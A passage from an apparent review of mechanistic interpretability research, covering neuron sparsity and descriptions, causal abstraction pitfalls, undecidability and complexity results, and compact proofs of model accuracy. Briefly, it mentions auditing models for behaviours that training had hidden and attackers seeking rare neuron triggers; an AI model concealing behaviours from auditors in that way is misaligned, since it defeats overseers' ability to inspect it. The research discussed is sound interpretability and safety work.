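They first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

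Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest. If the original loss was 2.0, it became 2.058, and the typical probability that the model gave to the right word fell from 13.5% to 12.8%. But small rises in loss can undo a lot of training, as the autoencoder results showed, and the same conversion into training compute works here. Suppose that loss falls with computing power like this:

*loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)*

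If we assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a loss 1.029 times as high corresponds to 1.029^−20, or 0.56, times the compute. The pruned model would then predict text about as well as a model trained with 56% of the compute. Changing the exponent from −0.05 to −0.1 raises that figure to 75%. A formula that allows for text nobody could predict can lower it. If 1.7 of the original loss of 2.0 is unavoidable and the rest scales with an exponent of −0.15, the figure is about 31%. When Bushnaq proposed reading losses this way, Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic, replied that the right curve is usually hard to find.

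All of these figures are well above the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, even though Tigges and colleagues pruned every layer and the autoencoder replaced activations at only one. But the neurons that stayed on kept their true activations, whereas the autoencoder had to rebuild activations from its dictionary. A model could pass the pruning test even if nobody understood any of the remaining neurons.

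Goodfire's figure also came from one model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai ran a version of the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each word-piece. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every word-piece. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times as high. The number rose less in the other families.

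| Dense family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per word-piece | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports Goodfire's claim that models rely on few of their neurons at a time. But the work of tracing a prediction through the network depends on the absolute number of neurons, and 286,000 for one word-piece is a lot to interpret.

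The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure omits the shared expert, a set of neurons that runs on every word-piece, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. A neuron looks selective if it fires strongly for only a few kinds of word-piece, but the router already limits which word-pieces reach it. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the word-pieces with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends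 much less on the word-piece. They also plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Describing one neuron

Tigges and colleagues also studied individual neurons, tracing which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

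AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. The description "Colorado" is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but passing that test doesn't show whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The automatic scoring method that Gao and colleagues criticised had a similar weakness.

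Predicting how strongly a neuron fires on each word-piece is harder. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much of that damage they could undo by simulating the neuron from its description. They recovered 73% of what the best possible stand-in could recover. If that stand-in could repair 80 units of damage out of 100, the simulation would repair about 58. The score also covers only strong activations, which matter most because neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range of activity.

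A model also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion word-pieces of ordinary text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions captured what excites a neuron most, but not that they captured everything that excites it.

### What a neuron writes

Much of the old evidence that individual neurons aren't readable concerned what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the model's output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it can only add one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to turn these lists into words.

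One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fires on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. An automatically generated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so researchers don't have to learn a new code for each layer. Facts were more spread out. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

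These results depend on the accuracy of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* in October that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the average used to build the lens, and they offered an improved version. The lens also handles longer ideas poorly, so counting the concepts it can name may miss part of what a neuron writes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Their advantage is that they are already part of the model, so they need no extra training or labels.

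Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the blocks of neurons called MLPs. Her prediction applies to well-trained networks working close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

The need for packing is greater in the stream, which is typically only a few thousand numbers long and has to carry what all the layers write. The largest Gemma 3, by comparison, has about 1.3 million neurons. Linsefors thinks that packing in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the effort. She also cites Goodfire's work on splitting weights into simple pieces, which found fewer pieces in use in the neuron blocks than there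 were neurons. If the neurons were packed, we would expect more pieces than neurons.

This would reconcile much of the evidence. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two numbers, which resembles the narrow stream more than a wide block of neurons. But superposition would still be a problem for anyone studying the stream or trying to explain attention, which takes its information from the stream.

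### From neurons to behaviour

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay did not justify the excitement over it. *MIT Technology Review* collected their objections, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

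Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The November papers partly answer Potts's first complaint, since they contain measurements. On the second, there is at least a practical gain. Replying to a summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), J Bostock pointed out that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders, so they would have no replacement model to correct with error nodes. Such circuits can be both small and faithful, according to November 2025 work by the research group Transluce, credited by inneratom-ai.

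Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting neurons that somebody can describe, and explaining what a network does takes more than that. Suppose researchers had a perfect description of every neuron involved when a model completes the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They would know that one neuron stands for Texas and another favours naming a capital. They would still have to work out how strongly each affects the answer, which other neurons push towards "Houston", and why attention moved the information about Dallas to the end of the sentence.

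What the descriptions miss also matters. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 resisted description, there would be about 40,000 of them. A rare mode like the tornado one barely affects an average score, but an attacker may look for the input that triggers it. For similar reasons, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* to see Goodfire's methods tried on jailbreaks and gibberish.

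The 73% score is for simulating one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model working normally. Simulating many neurons at once would be one way to measure how far describing neurons is from explaining behaviour. If descriptions replaced all the neurons in one layer and then the next, errors in the first layer would feed into the second. The model's performance after that would be a fair estimate of how much the descriptions explain.

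## How can we tell whether an explanation of a network is the right one?

Cammarata's essay describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When researchers removed 18 neurons that an attribution graph had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of only 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group clearly matters, but Yavuz (2026) points out in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that the experiment doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons the effect requires, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

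An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation the network performs. Researchers can't tell whether it does from the network's numbers alone, so they rely on tests, but an unfaithful explanation can pass any of the common ones.

### Removing and swapping

The simplest test is to remove a component, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour gets worse, the component is necessary for it. Researchers can also remove everything else. If the behaviour remains, the component is sufficient for it. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

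Neuroscientists also learn about brains by studying the effects of damage to particular parts. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this and other methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers fully understand, the 6502 microprocessor found in early home computers. They simulated the chip running three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. Each transistor performs a tiny step of logic that isn't specific to any game, so it would be naive to call the ones that only *Donkey Kong* needed "Donkey Kong transistors".

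Yavuz found a similarly misleading result in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to pick the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But the 12 selected neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they probably carried little information about any particular capital. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other questions, the preference barely changed. Zeroing the neurons had removed a roughly constant signal that the model depended on.

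Swapping in activations from another input is a better test because it keeps a component within its normal range and changes only what differs between the two inputs. Yavuz did this in three other small models, using two-step questions like the Lion King riddle. For each question, Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model came to prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", over the right one. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

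Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, and the others needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference without the other. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons, but these results are a good reason not to treat such a group as *the* explanation of an answer.

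### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, which requires a simple algorithm and the network to respond in the same way to matching interventions. For the Dallas question, the proposed algorithm might be to find the city's state and then that state's capital.

Replacing Texas with California inside the model, which made it answer "Sacramento", resembles one half of such a test. The other half is to make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same answer. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of questions, each time taking the activations that supposedly represent the U.S. state in one question and copying them into the network as it processes the other. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

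The state may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the state. They make the swap in the new list and then convert the list back into activations.

A score of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap tried. Several algorithms can get that score, so we can't conclude from it alone that the network runs this one.

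### Two explanations of one network

XOR is the rule "one or the other, but not both". The network below applies it to two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

*N1 = ReLU(a + b), N2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), L = ReLU(N1 − 2 × N2)*

*N3 = ReLU(a − b), N4 = ReLU(b − a), R = ReLU(N3 + N4)*

The network answers yes if *L + R* is greater than 0.5.

| a, b | N1, N2 | L | N3, N4 | R | Answer |
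|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |

One researcher keeps N1, N2 and L, removes everything else, and still gets the right answer in all four cases. She concludes that the network checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are. Another keeps N3, N4 and R and gets the same result. He concludes that the network checks for *a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*. Each explanation uses three neurons, so neither is simpler by that measure. If either researcher had instead removed only the three neurons they kept, the answers would have stayed the same, and those neurons would have seemed to do nothing.

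We can expose both mistakes by swapping values between inputs. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and we give N1 and N2 their values from (1, 1). L falls to 0, so the first researcher predicts "no". But R is still 1, and the network answers "yes". The same swap on N3 and N4 refutes the second researcher. Both results fit the explanation that the network runs both routes and either is enough.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass such tests in real trained networks. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then took two candidate algorithms and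 looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both passed the swap test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

The 45,543 figure is less alarming than it looks, because a circuit can easily get all four XOR cases right. The 159 matches are more serious because they survived swaps. The number of explanations also grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks have fewer possible explanations.

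Researchers disagree about how much this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, different inputs lead to circuits that look different but are interchangeable. If that is typical, it matters little which one researchers choose. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable, so two competent analysts could report different mechanisms for the same behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found another problem. Circuits made of large components looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons varied between inputs for a single task.

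### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested so many spots that some were bound to seem responsive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper from Méloux's group, argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods often produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

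*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with randomised weights. A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, using examples, and then used each description to judge which words activated the feature. The scores for these judgements were similar for random and trained networks in many settings, especially with larger models. They fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared.

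The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate. A random network passes along information about which word it received, so a feature for the word "river" can be real even though the network learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The scores didn't reflect this difference. A good score shows that a description fits the activations, but not that the network learned the feature.

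The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. *The Dead Salmons* tried this with BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes were used to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers' results were significant. In another model, a probe could partly predict a place's location from its name before any layer had processed the name, and the trained layers improved the prediction only slightly.

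This check also takes little compute, because 20 random networks are enough. If the trained network were no different from them, it would have at most a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all, which is just under the usual 5% threshold.

### When every algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any alignment map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the task with a perfect score.

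The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task and that it has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every input produces distinct activations at every layer, and that each layer has some set of activations that would lead to each possible output. The activations then identify the inputs involved in a swap. From those inputs, one can work out the algorithm's output and choose activations that make the network produce the same output. A complicated enough map can have all of this built in, so the agreement comes from the map rather than the network.

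Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, this algorithm scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a separate experiment, a map scored low on names that were not in its training data.

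The proof doesn't work if the maps are restricted to linear functions, such as rotations. But a network might store some information non-linearly, and linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The restriction may not matter much in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored non-linearly. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because most researchers were looking with linear tools.

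Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a model that correctly matches "is" and "are" to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output.

Suppose this neuron has the value −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", while the direction that controls the verb has the value −1 for any singular subject and would be positive for a plural one. A researcher uses a map that rotates these two numbers by 45 degrees, so that each new number mixes gender and verb. In a sentence about a man, she replaces one of the mixed numbers with its value from a sentence about a woman. When she rotates back, half of the gender difference of 6 has been added to the verb direction, raising it from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". It looks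 as if gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

This case is easy to catch because the unaltered model writes "is" after both "man" and "woman". It would be harder to catch if the idle feature usually occurred with the real cause, since ordinary behaviour would then fit the false explanation too. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, verb agreement and adding two-digit numbers.

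### Stricter standards

Some of these failures call for more tests. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method by five questions. Do its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? How much of the behaviour do its explanations account for? Do its results hold with a new random seed, different settings or a rephrased input? Are the parts it identifies necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? Do its explanations help people predict what the model will do or fix its errors?

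Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If removing a circuit lowers performance by 30 points on the target and by 10 on each of three unrelated tasks, its specificity is 30/60, or 0.5. Components like Yavuz's 12 neurons would score low if their constant signal mattered to many tasks. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives, such as random directions, and to report all five results, not just the favourable ones. They acknowledge that running all the tests requires substantial resources and that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary.

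Another proposal is to prefer explanations that compress the observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that we understand a phenomenon when we can describe it far more briefly than by listing the observations, and can use the description to predict new ones. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace thousands of measurements of a pendulum's path. They add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

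This standard works well against the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof. A map that amounts to a lookup table grows with the list of inputs, so it compresses nothing and fails on a name that isn't on the list. The standard doesn't help with the XOR network, where both wrong explanations were shorter than the right one. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks.

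Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, as well as its final answers. This rules out many false explanations. But a step such as "find the state" is not a list of numbers, so someone has to decide which activations count as matching it, the same choice that caused trouble for alignment maps.

### What more data can settle

Statistical methods can correct errors like the dead salmon result. Comparisons with random networks, corrections for multiple tests and checks on fresh inputs all catch results that come from luck or from the form of the network. The XOR mistake needed a better experiment, because the first researcher would have learned nothing from a million more runs with the right-hand route removed. *The Dead Salmons* proves that when some explanation fits perfectly, adding new kinds of intervention can shrink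 the set of explanations that fit but never enlarge it. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

Other disagreements are about what to describe. In the XOR network, N1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. One person reads it as "at least one input is on" and another as "how many inputs are on". Both readings correctly predict the network's yes or no after every possible swap between inputs, so no such experiment can distinguish them. If we also wanted to predict the size of L, which reaches 2 when N1 is 2 and N2 is 0, we would need the count. *The Dead Salmons* argues that the best explanation is objective once researchers have chosen which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. But the data can't determine those choices.

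This isn't unusual in science. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can write using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two versions describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use whichever is convenient. A user can safely choose between rival explanations of a neural network this way only if they also make the same predictions about the interventions and inputs that matter to that user. For example, if someone trusted the first researcher's account of the XOR network and removed N1, N2 and L to stop it from outputting yes, it would still output yes.

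## Are there mathematical limits on explaining a network?

Some researchers argue that no experiment could fully explain a large network. Most of their arguments rest on theorems, which apply to real networks only if those networks meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Undecidability

The boldest claim is that no procedure can determine whether an AI system will behave as intended. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) bases this claim on Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints a certain password. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

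To see why, suppose you had a checker that could always determine whether a program would ever print the password. You could use it to find out whether any other program, P, ever finishes. You would write a new program that runs P, throws away its output and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if P finishes, so checking for the password would also show whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the same proof for properties in general.

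This doesn't apply directly to a trained network. A network handles each input in a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. It also has a limited number of possible inputs, so someone with unlimited time could try them all. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces and reads 1,000 of them, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs. Nobody could try that many, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no procedure can reverse-engineer every system of a certain kind, but the proof is for systems whose parts can take infinitely many values, while a weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536.

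Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print the password. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program works, such as whether a network has a feature for Texas. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits, such as being moral, are decidable.

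The theorem is more relevant to agents that run code. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies it to agents whose interaction with their environment may never end. For example, an agent might run any script a user sends it. One user's script searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To know whether the agent will ever delete the files, you would have to settle the conjecture. Even a perfect understanding of the agent's network wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in the script.

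Stopping every script after an hour would make the question decidable again, since you could find the answer by running the script for an hour. Melo and colleagues similarly propose designing AI systems so that they are guaranteed to stop. This is a sensible precaution, but it only turns an impossible problem into one that may take far too much computation to solve.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

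In the previous section, Yavuz tried every subset of 12 neurons, which took 4,096 tests. Each extra neuron doubles the number of tests, so 40 neurons would need about a trillion and 100 would need about 10^30. A better method might not have to test every subset. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies whether such methods can exist.

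Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of finding a circuit, within a size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-complete, like checking a network against a rule, so probably no method is fast in every case. The problem stays hard even if the number of layers is limited. Accepting a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help either, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They got similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for finding a small set whose activations carry a behaviour over from one input to another.

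Finding a small circuit that works on every input is even harder. You can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input may require searching all of them for an exception.

Some useful questions take little computing to answer, though. One is which neurons fire strongly on one list of examples and weakly on another. It is also fast to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 removals.

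A circuit that works on one input can fail on another, as the XOR network from the previous section shows. On the input (1, 0), we can remove R, N3, N4 and N2 one after another, and the network still correctly answers yes. Removing N1 as well changes the answer to no, so N1 is essential, and we are left with a circuit made of N1 and L. This circuit is right on three of the four inputs, but on (1, 1), N1 and L are both 2 and the circuit answers yes instead of no. Adolfi and colleagues think this kind of gap partly explains why circuits often seem faithful on a test set and then fail elsewhere.

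These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, but they don't show that trained networks are. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on large instances of an NP-complete problem, even though it is hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input versions of several circuit problems can be translated into a form these solvers accept. The versions that cover every input are harder to translate. The results also cover only plain networks of neurons without attention, although transformers contain such networks.

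Adolfi and colleagues suspect that circuits are hard to find in real networks too, because existing methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour. This disagreement is weak evidence, since methods would also disagree if a network had several circuits that did the same job, as the XOR network does. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze" the field, and they recommend looking for easier questions whose answers are still useful.

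### Does a short explanation exist?

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let people understand a network if no explanation were short enough for a person to follow. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large.

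They also argue that a summary loses the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and these situations are often the dangerous ones. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

It can be proved that most strings of digits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. But trained weights are not typical strings. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to explain networks mathematically, gives the example of AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. The rules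 of the games, the training program and the random numbers it used are enough to reproduce every weight, so AlphaZero has a very short description. But this description tells you almost nothing about why AlphaZero makes a particular move.

So a description can be short without explaining anything. A phone book is long and hard to shorten, but everyone understands how it works. A language model has to store a huge number of facts, and a complete account of it would have to list them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that such an account won't fit in a paragraph, but neither will biology. Nobody knows whether the rest of the model is more like a phone book, with many entries of a few understandable kinds, or consists mostly of exceptions that interact with one another. The best evidence so far comes from much smaller models or from single prompts.

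*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the view that faithful explanations must become too complex to be useful as systems grow. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists continue to study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks current methods may well fail, but sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

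This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the project is hopeless, but it doesn't show that a short account exists. A file of random digits is also closed and deterministic, and no amount of access would reveal a pattern in it. Biologists are content to understand many parts of an organism without being able to predict everything it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

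### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how much is lost when an explanation leaves things out. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, with a single attention head and no block of neurons. They then tried to prove how accurate the models were.

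The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, inputs, and running a model on all of them takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and requires no understanding of the model. But with ten numbers instead of four, it would take roughly 170 billion times as many operations.

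The researchers also worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and the model copies whatever the head attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 59, and the other two are much smaller, then 60 gets about 77% of the attention and 59 gets nearly all the rest, so the model answers 60.

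This knowledge allows a much shorter proof. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of small numbers can't push the model's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. We can therefore show that the model is right about 5, 12, 60, 30 by checking simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 60, 30 and 12, 12, 60, 30. These inputs contain at most three different numbers, so there are at most 64^3, or 262,144, combinations to check, with a few variants of each. The proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying every input. With ten numbers instead of four, it would take only about six times as many operations.

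But this proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31%, even though the models are just as good as before. The guarantee is lower because the proof assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, and when a model fails on a simple input, the proof no longer covers the mixed inputs that depend on it.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by considering two numbers at a time, the largest and the last. For each pair, they grouped together all the other numbers that were small enough and assumed the worst about them. The best version of this proof guaranteed 70.2%.

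| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |

A more careful use of the explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two parts, and as some number rises, one part falls from 10 to 0 while the other rises from 0 to 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. If you know how the second part changes on average, you can add that average to the first part before looking for the worst case, and the proof guarantees 10. Without this trick, the shortest proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy.

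The results also give researchers a way to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues described the attention head as responding only to the size of a number. This description was more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others, and where it was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees. An explanation that leaves out something important can pass a weak experimental test, but it can't support a tight guarantee without extra work to cover what it leaves out.

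A proof has to assume that small errors from the parts of a network that nobody understands combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 could add up to 100, though with random signs the total would usually be around 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the attention head's tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. That model had only one layer. In a model with a hundred layers, errors could build up in many more places, and there may be no short explanation of why they don't.

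The task also had an unusually clear definition of success, which a proof about harmful outputs would lack.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to replace worst-case assumptions with reasonable guesses. If an explanation gives no reason to think that two errors are related, ARC's methods treat them as unrelated. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, and it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

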